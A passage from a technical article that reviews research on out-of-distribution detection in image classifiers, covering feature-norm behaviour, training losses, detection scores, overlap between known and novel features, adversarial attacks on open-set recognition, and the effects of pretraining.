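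Van den Bergh and colleagues instead recommend giving the sample unknowns a class of their own. Training with cross-entropy then favours a high probability for this extra class, which requires a long **z**. For example, suppose there are ten classes in total, all weight vectors have length 1, and **z** has a cosine of 0.8 with the correct class's vector and 0 with its closest competitor's. A probability above 99% then requires **z** to have a length of at least 5.7, and a length of 8.5 is always enough. Sample unknowns therefore no longer pull similar known classes towards the origin.

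The extra class is the same "background" class that did much worse than the Objectosphere loss in Dhamija and colleagues' digit experiment. Their ranking can change when the sample unknowns resemble the known classes. The next table shows results for a ResNet-50 on the hardest ImageNet part. Operational accuracy is the share of all test images that are either unknown and rejected, or known, accepted and correctly classified, at a threshold chosen on validation images.

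| Training | AUROC: softmax probability | AUROC: PostMax | AUROC: GHOST | Operational accuracy: softmax probability | Operational accuracy: PostMax | Operational accuracy: GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 86.4% | 88.7% | 88.6% | 78.2% | 79.1% | 78.7% |
| Extra class | 86.5% | 89.5% | 89.4% | 70.7% | 79.4% | 78.5% |
| Outlier Exposure | 87.5% | 86.8% | 87.8% | 72.6% | 75.5% | 73.8% |
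| Objectosphere | 87.8% | 86.3% | 88.4% | 75.2% | 71.4% | 74.9% |

With the softmax probability as the score, the two losses that manipulate magnitude have a higher AUROC than cross-entropy, but their operational accuracy is 3 to 6 points lower. Collapse therefore hurts the treatment of particular known classes at a fixed threshold more than it hurts the overall ranking of known and unknown images, which AUROC measures.

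The paper treats training and scoring as separate stages and tests every combination of five training methods and five scores. The extra class works well only with a suitable score. Its operational accuracy is 70.7% with the softmax probability, well below ordinary training, but 79.4% with PostMax, the best result in the table. No score raises Outlier Exposure or Objectosphere to the level of cross-entropy, because a score can't separate images whose features already overlap.

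The improvement over ordinary training is only 0.3 points, though. Cross-entropy with PostMax reaches 79.1% without any sample unknowns, and van den Bergh and colleagues repeated only their small-scale experiments, so the difference could easily be chance. The extra class doesn't fully protect similar classes either. In the digit experiment, networks with the extra class handled as few as 67.0% of 1s correctly with one of the scores, although the paper's text gives 83.8% as the minimum for methods that don't manipulate magnitude.

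The problem hardly appears on small datasets, so tests on them would not have revealed the failure on ImageNet. With four CIFAR-10 classes as the known data and 50 CIFAR-100 classes as unknowns, Outlier Exposure raised the AUROC of the softmax probability from 91.6% to 98.2%.

### Which scores suit which networks

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 OOD detection scores in a VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and in a fine-tuned vision transformer. The known data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. They sorted the OOD datasets into near, middle and far by their distance from the known data in CLIP's feature space. For each setting, they identified the group of best-performing scores whose results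 did not differ significantly.

| OOD images | Leading scores in VGG-13 | Leading scores in the vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy and maximum logit | Mixed, with no type ahead |
| Middle | CTM, fDBD and energy | Reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD and nearest-neighbour guidance | Residual scores and pNML |

CTM compares the direction of **z** with the class averages, and fDBD measures how far **z** lies from the boundaries between classes. Nearest-neighbour guidance combines a confidence score with similarity to training images. Reconstruction and residual scores measure how much of **z** lies outside the directions in which known images vary most. pNML computes a score from the predicted probabilities and the training features.

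For the convolutional network, scores that depend on magnitude are among the best for near OOD images, but scores that depend more on direction and position become more competitive as the images become less similar to the training data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier observe that, for far OOD images, scores unaffected by the norm replace norm-sensitive logit scores among the best.

They attribute the contrast between the two networks to how tightly the features cluster. In VGG-13, the class weight vectors closely matched the class averages, with a mismatch of 0.03 to 0.13, compared with 0.85 to 1.27 in the transformer. Measurements of this kind correlated with the ranking of the scores. A predictor fitted on VGG-13 networks used them to choose a shortlist of scores for ResNet-18 networks. The best score on this shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best possible choice than the strongest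 single score did. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, the predictor did about as well as a random shortlist of the same size.

The comparison can't separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining, since only the transformer was pretrained. Its rankings also don't transfer directly to ImageNet. Mahalanobis++ was rarely among the best scores on the smaller datasets, but on ImageNet it ranked first in 34% of cases, more often than any other score.

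### Possible causes of the reversal

The same network can respond more strongly to some OOD images than to familiar ones, and more weakly to others. In Müller and Hein's plots, noise produces a short **z** in many of the same networks in which NINCO photographs produce a long one. A detailed photograph of a new object can match many filters, whereas a plain image gives most filters little to respond to.

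Van den Bergh and colleagues varied the training loss while keeping the data and architecture fixed. The loss changed the vector lengths for both known and unknown images, and in some cases made them overlap. The same training on a Swin-B transformer gave a similar ranking of methods. These experiments show that the loss is a cause of magnitude collapse, but they don't show that it explains why natural OOD images have a longer **z** in the networks that Müller and Hein examined.

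Fine-tuning also affects how much the lengths vary. Müller and Hein compared the augreg ViT-B/16 with augreg2, which started from the same pretrained weights but was fine-tuned with a different learning rate and different augmentations. The lengths varied little in the first network and strongly in the second. On NINCO, the Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 31.3% in the first network and 69.8% in the second, which scaling reduced to 45.9%. The second network was slightly more accurate. The comparison shows the effect of the whole fine-tuning recipe but can't separate the effect of the learning rate from that of any one augmentation. It also doesn't address whether unfamiliar images have greater or smaller lengths than familiar ones.

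Pretraining on a larger collection could plausibly lengthen **z** for novel objects, because the network may have learned to recognise them before fine-tuning. But the reversal also occurs without it, so pretraining can't be the whole explanation.

The number of classes is a weaker candidate explanation for the reversal. The reversal appears in work on large datasets, while the clearest examples of the usual direction come from small networks with a few classes. But these networks also differ in depth, image size and training, and none of the comparisons here varies only the number of classes. Müller and Hein suggest instead that Park and colleagues' results reflect simple networks and very long training, though they don't test these factors separately either.

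Normalization layers are no better established as a cause. Kang and colleagues found similar drops in magnitude in networks with batch normalization, with layer normalization and with neither, but they tested rotated and noisy images in small networks, not novel objects on ImageNet. Batch normalization may enlarge isolated high activations, which strongly affect the Euclidean length because each activation is squared. A single activation of 10 adds as much to the squared length as 100 activations of 1. This could make **z** longer for some OOD images, but showing that it does would require comparing networks that differ only in their normalization layers.

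### Checking the direction before using the norm

An engineer can check the direction with a sample of known images that played no part in training and a sample of unfamiliar images like those the system will meet. The check takes four steps:

1. Compute the length of **z** for every image.
2. Calculate the AUROC with the length as the score, separately for each kind of unfamiliar image.
3. Plot the lengths of both groups.
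4. Compare the average lengths of the known classes.

An AUROC well above 50% means the usual direction holds for that kind of image, and one well below 50% means it is reversed. With 100 images in each group, chance moves the AUROC by about 4 points in either direction, so 55% is weak evidence that the usual direction holds. With 1,000 in each group, chance moves it by about 1.3 points.

The plot is needed because an AUROC near 50% does not rule out a useful difference. If half of the unfamiliar images have a shorter **z** than every known image and the other half a longer one, the AUROC is 50%, although two thresholds would separate the groups perfectly. A score that penalises deviations in both directions, such as GHOST, suits this case better than the norm. If lengths differ greatly between the known classes, a single minimum length will reject many images of the classes with the shortest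 vectors.

Noise can't replace real photographs in this check because it often produces a short **z** even in networks where novel objects produce a long one. NINCO is a reasonable starting point for an ImageNet classifier. For a specialised classifier, the engineer will usually have to collect images of objects outside its classes, preferably taken with the same camera in the same surroundings.

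A Mahalanobis detector can also be tested without OOD images by computing the score of the zero vector. If the detector accepts this vector, scaling the activations to length one is worth trying. Both checks need repeating after any fine-tuning, as the two ViT-B/16 networks with the same pretrained weights show.

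## Unfamiliar images that contain familiar features

Some unfamiliar images activate a network much as a known class does, even if unfamiliar images usually have a shorter **z** in that network. Pearce and colleagues trained a LeNet on three classes of clothing, including ankle boots, and showed it handwritten digits. The network consistently classified the digits as ankle boots, with high confidence, because their activations fell in the same region of the final layer as the boots' activations.

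If a known image and an OOD image have the same **z**, every score computed from **z** gives them the same value. If the activations of 30% of the OOD images are distributed exactly like those of known images, and a detector separates the other 70% perfectly, its AUROC is 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 50%, or 85%, and its FPR95 is at least 28.5%. Improving on these figures requires information from outside the final layer.

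### Overlap and extrapolation

Through softmax extrapolation, an unfamiliar image can also get high confidence without resembling any known image. In the invented dog, cat and truck network, the dog's **z** is (4, 0, 3, 0). An unfamiliar image with a **z** of (12, 0, 9, 0) is far from the dogs, but the softmax gives it even higher confidence because its **z** is three times as long. A detector with a record of the dogs' **z** values can reject that image, but it can't reject an unfamiliar image whose **z** is (4, 0, 3, 0).

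Pearce and colleagues used this difference to estimate how much each problem contributes to detection errors. They computed two scores for the same ResNet-18 networks. One was the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is low when the softmax is confident. For the other, they fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the **z** of the training images and measured how densely those images fill the region around a new one. They then divided the missing AUROC into two parts:

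$$\text{extrapolation} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{density}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{entropy}}$$

$$\text{overlap} = 100\% - \text{AUROC}_{\text{density}}$$

The extrapolation part also includes the effect of similarity between known classes, which lowers the networks' confidence on some known images. Pearce and colleagues checked whether performance dropped because some top probabilities round to exactly 1 and so can't be ranked against each other, but it didn't for these networks. The table gives averages over five runs, with the other four datasets as the OOD images each time.

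| Trained on | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, density | Extrapolation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 99.5% | 3.2% | 0.5% |
| Fashion MNIST | 88.7% | 98.5% | 9.7% | 1.5% |
| House numbers | 90.9% | 93.2% | 2.3% | 6.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 89.3% | 3.6% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 82.5% | 2.0% | 17.5% |
| Average | 88.4% | 92.6% | 4.2% | 7.4% |

(The paper prints 0.7% for overlap with CIFAR-10, but its own average requires 10.7%.)

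Overlap is the larger part on average, and Pearce and colleagues conclude that it causes more of the failures. However, extrapolation is the larger part for the two simple greyscale datasets, unlike the three datasets of colour photographs.

The conclusion depends on how well the density score uses **z**. Any error it makes counts as overlap, even if a better score could have avoided it, so 7.4% is closer to an upper bound than to an exact measurement. If a better score recovered just 1.6 points of it, the two parts would be equal. Pearce and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by extensively tuning the Gaussian mixture for AUROC on OOD images. The density score is therefore better than an engineer without OOD images would get.

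Even an exact model of the known images can be a poor detector, as Li and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example. Known values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and OOD values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The known values are less dense at −1.5 than at 1, so −1.5 gets a lower familiarity score from a density model. But −1.5 is about 150 times as likely under the known curve as under the OOD curve, while 1 is equally likely under both. Making this comparison requires information about where the OOD images lie, which the density of known images doesn't provide.

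They found the same conflict in the features of an ImageNet ResNet-50. They described each class with a Gaussian distribution, then gradually replaced the measured covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike. As they did so, the model fitted known images worse but detected novel ones better. The error left by a density score therefore doesn't measure overlap alone. Training a classifier on both known and OOD features, as Li and colleagues also did, measures overlap more directly.

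### Easy and hard novel classes

If shared features cause the errors, novel classes that resemble known ones should be harder to detect. Vaze and colleagues built their easy and hard test sets to vary this resemblance. ImageNet's categories form a tree, in which "elephant" lies below "mammal" and "mammal" below "vertebrate". For each candidate class, they added up the number of steps through the tree to each of the thousand known classes. They put a thousand classes with large totals in the easy set and a thousand with small totals in the hard set.

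Bird species were compared by how often each of 312 visible attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, occurs in them. A hard novel species shares many attributes with at least one known species. Aircraft models were also sorted by attributes.

The table gives the AUROC of two detectors with a ResNet-50. For each class, ARPL learns a point that represents everything outside the class, and it uses the distance from these points as its score.

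| Known classes | Maximum logit, easy | Maximum logit, hard | ARPL, easy | ARPL, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bird species | 88.3% | 79.3% | 83.5% | 75.5% |
| 50 aircraft models | 90.7% | 82.3% | 87.0% | 77.7% |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 78.7% | 72.8% | 79.3% | 74.0% |

The hard classes lower AUROC by 5 to 9 points, whichever detector is used. The number of novel classes matters far less. When Vaze and colleagues increased it from 1,000 to 10,000 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, performance fell by about 0.6%.

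The ImageNet sets probably understate the effect of visual resemblance. Position in a tree of categories is only a rough guide to appearance. The distances are also summed over all thousand classes, so a novel class that looks almost exactly like one known class could end up in the easy set if the other 999 are far away.

In Wang and colleagues' later tests of the maximum logit, the gap between the two ImageNet sets was still about 5 points.

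ImageNet-O consists of images from outside the thousand ImageNet classes that a classifier confidently assigned to one of those classes. This selection ensures that the classifier's own softmax probability detects them poorly, so the result doesn't show how often an ordinary novel image would cause the same error. Results from other networks are more informative, because if those networks are also confident about these images, the misleading features are common to networks trained on ImageNet rather than peculiar to one.

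An image can also contain familiar features without showing an object. Li and colleagues tested ImageNet networks on the "striped" class of a texture collection. The maximum softmax probability, maximum logit, energy and entropy all performed about as well as chance at identifying these images as out-of-distribution. The networks may have learned to detect stripes from the zebras and other striped things in ImageNet, though Li and colleagues don't test this explanation.

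### A dog next to a horse

A photograph of a dog next to a horse contains a familiar object and a novel one. In a network that ends with average pooling and a linear layer, the logit of the whole image is the average of the logits at its P positions:

$$\ell_k = \mathbf{w}_k \cdot \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \mathbf{z}_p = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \mathbf{w}_k \cdot \mathbf{z}_p$$

A high dog logit at the dog's positions can therefore make up for a low dog logit at the horse's positions. To show how much, this example uses the dog weights from earlier (1 for muzzle, −0.5 for pointed ears, 0.5 for fur and −0.5 for wheels). In the same order, the cat weights are −0.5, 1, 0.5 and −0.5, and the truck weights are −0.5, −0.5, −1 and 1. The example ignores any effect of one object on the activations at the other's positions.

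| Image | **z** | Maximum logit | Maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog fills the image | 4, 0, 3, 0 | 5.5 | 1.00 |
| Horse fills the image | 1, 0, 3, 0 | 2.5 | 0.82 |
| Two thirds dog, one third horse | 3, 0, 3, 0 | 4.5 | 0.99 |
| Two thirds dog, one third blank wall | 2.7, 0, 2, 0 | 3.7 | 0.98 |
| Half dog, half cat | 2, 2, 3, 0 | 2.5 | 0.50 |

The image of the dog with the horse scores higher than the image of the same dog against a blank wall, because the horse's fur raises the dog logit, so no threshold on either score can reject the image with the horse while accepting the one with the wall.

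The dog with the cat has the opposite problem. Both animals are familiar, but the image has the same maximum logit as the horse on its own, and a lower softmax probability. Li and colleagues found a similar effect in real ImageNet photographs, where images that human annotators gave several labels had much higher uncertainty than the others. The logit-based scores distinguished these multi-label images from images of novel classes with an AUROC of only about 60%.

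Scoring each object separately would correct both errors in this example. An object detector would draw a box around each animal, and the classifier would compute a score for each box. The dog and the cat would each get 5.5, and the horse would get 2.5 wherever it stood. The system could then report which object is unfamiliar instead of rejecting the whole photograph.

But this works only if the object detector finds the horse. A detector trained only on dogs, cats and trucks may treat a horse as background, in which case the classifier never scores it. Dietterich and Guyer's proposal therefore starts with a detector for interesting regions of any kind.

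Scoring more objects also creates more chances for a false alarm. If the threshold accepts 95% of known objects and errors are independent, all five objects in a familiar scene pass only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). And scoring a novel object in its own box doesn't help when it has the features of a known class.

### Changing an image to look familiar or novel

An attacker can add familiar features to an unfamiliar image by changing its pixels in ways a person may hardly notice. Dietterich and Guyer expected this to be easier than making a known image look novel.

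*Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen and colleagues) tested attacks that make novel images look familiar and attacks that make known images look novel, using a small convolutional network with 20 known classes from TinyImageNet. Before the attacks, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 83%. Changing only the novel images lowered it to 1%, and changing only the known images lowered it to 6% with the same limit on the size of the changes. Creating false familiarity was somewhat easier, but both attacks almost completely reversed the ranking of known and novel images.

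The order changed when the attacker couldn't tell known images from novel ones and altered them all in the same direction. Making every image look familiar raised the scores of both groups, so known images still mostly ranked above novel ones. Making every image look novel lowered the known images' scores more than the novel images' scores, which destroyed that ranking.

AUROC understates the danger of the first attack. The attack could raise the median score of the altered images above 99% of the scores of the unaltered test images. A detector in use, with its threshold fixed beforehand, would then accept most altered images, known or novel, even though the AUROC had hardly changed. These results come from one dataset and one network, so the difference between the two directions may be larger or smaller in others.

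### Features that don't need to register novelty

Li and colleagues argue that such failures occur because training rewards only features that separate the known classes. This is why their network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks could hardly tell dogs from cats. In another of their examples, a LeNet trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks with high confidence, nearly the same as for real trucks.

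In their view, existing detectors therefore measure the wrong thing. Feature-based detectors measure whether **z** is far from the training features, and logit-based detectors measure whether the network is uncertain which known label fits, but neither measures whether the image came from another distribution. A dog can be novel even if its **z** is like a cat's and one label is obviously the best fit.

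Accounting for uncertainty in the network's weights doesn't solve this problem either. Li and colleagues trained a last layer to separate aeroplanes, dogs and trucks and estimated how uncertain its weights were. As they added training images of the three classes, this uncertainty shrank and out-of-distribution detection got worse. More images of known classes make the weights more certain without making novel objects less likely to appear.

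The argument shows that detection is not guaranteed, but it does not show that detection must fail. A feature can separate known from novel images even if training never rewarded it for doing so, and the filtering account gives a reason to expect this often. If small class weights suppress signs of novelty, as Rabinowitz and colleagues argue, a detector that uses **z** directly could recover those signs, but not information that never reached **z**.

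### Richer classes and pretraining

The best way to address the problem Li and colleagues raise is to change what the network has to learn. A network that must also distinguish foxes, wolves and many breeds of dog can't rely on a few features that separate animals from vehicles. In Dietterich and Guyer's experiment, for example, training with 80 extra classes raised AUROC by almost 13 points. Pretraining on a large image collection has a similar effect before the network learns the known classes.

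Pearce and colleagues repeated their measurements with an EfficientNet-B1 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on five new datasets: satellite images, tissue samples, pets, flowers and bean leaves. The density score had an average AUROC of 100.0% after rounding, so the estimated overlap fell from 7.4% to 0.0%. Entropy alone reached an AUROC of 99.5%.

In this comparison, the network and the datasets change along with the pretraining. Satellite images and flowers differ so much that even a network without pretraining might separate them well. Pearce and colleagues also list results from an earlier study by Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, which suggest a smaller benefit from pretraining. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, pretraining raised the AUROC of the softmax score from 91.8% to 95.7% on house numbers, and from 77.6% to 83.8% on a mixture of datasets.

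Depth may help for a related reason. Filters in later layers cover more of the image, so they can respond to a more complete object, which an unfamiliar image is less likely to contain. In small networks trained on digits or clothing, Pearce and colleagues found that extra layers clearly improved detection even after accuracy had stopped rising.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining helps. On the novel classes of ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit had an FPR95 of 80.4% with a ResNet-50 and 44.8% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large transformer pretrained on images from the internet. This is a big improvement, but the transformer still accepts nearly half of the novel images as familiar.

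The larger network's features contain most of the information needed to detect novel objects. A linear classifier trained on features of both known and novel objects had an AUROC error of a little over 5%, while the best ordinary detector did clearly worse. Using the OOD images to choose the most useful directions in **z** made up much of the difference between the two. Pretraining thus weakens the objection that the features don't distinguish novel objects from known ones, but an engineer without examples of the novel objects still doesn't know which features to use.

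Some of the improvement may also come from pretraining on the "novel" classes. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumped for those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, while accuracy barely changed. The images in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already trained on the classes in the test. Vaze and colleagues noticed the same problem with a vision transformer in their ImageNet tests. For their tests on birds, cars and aircraft, they avoided pretraining on ImageNet, which contains some of the same classes, and instead pretrained without labels on Places, a dataset of scene photographs.

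Exposure to a class during pretraining is useful to an engineer if it helps the system reject that class. But it makes the test a poor guide to how well the system rejects objects that are in neither the pretraining data nor the known classes.
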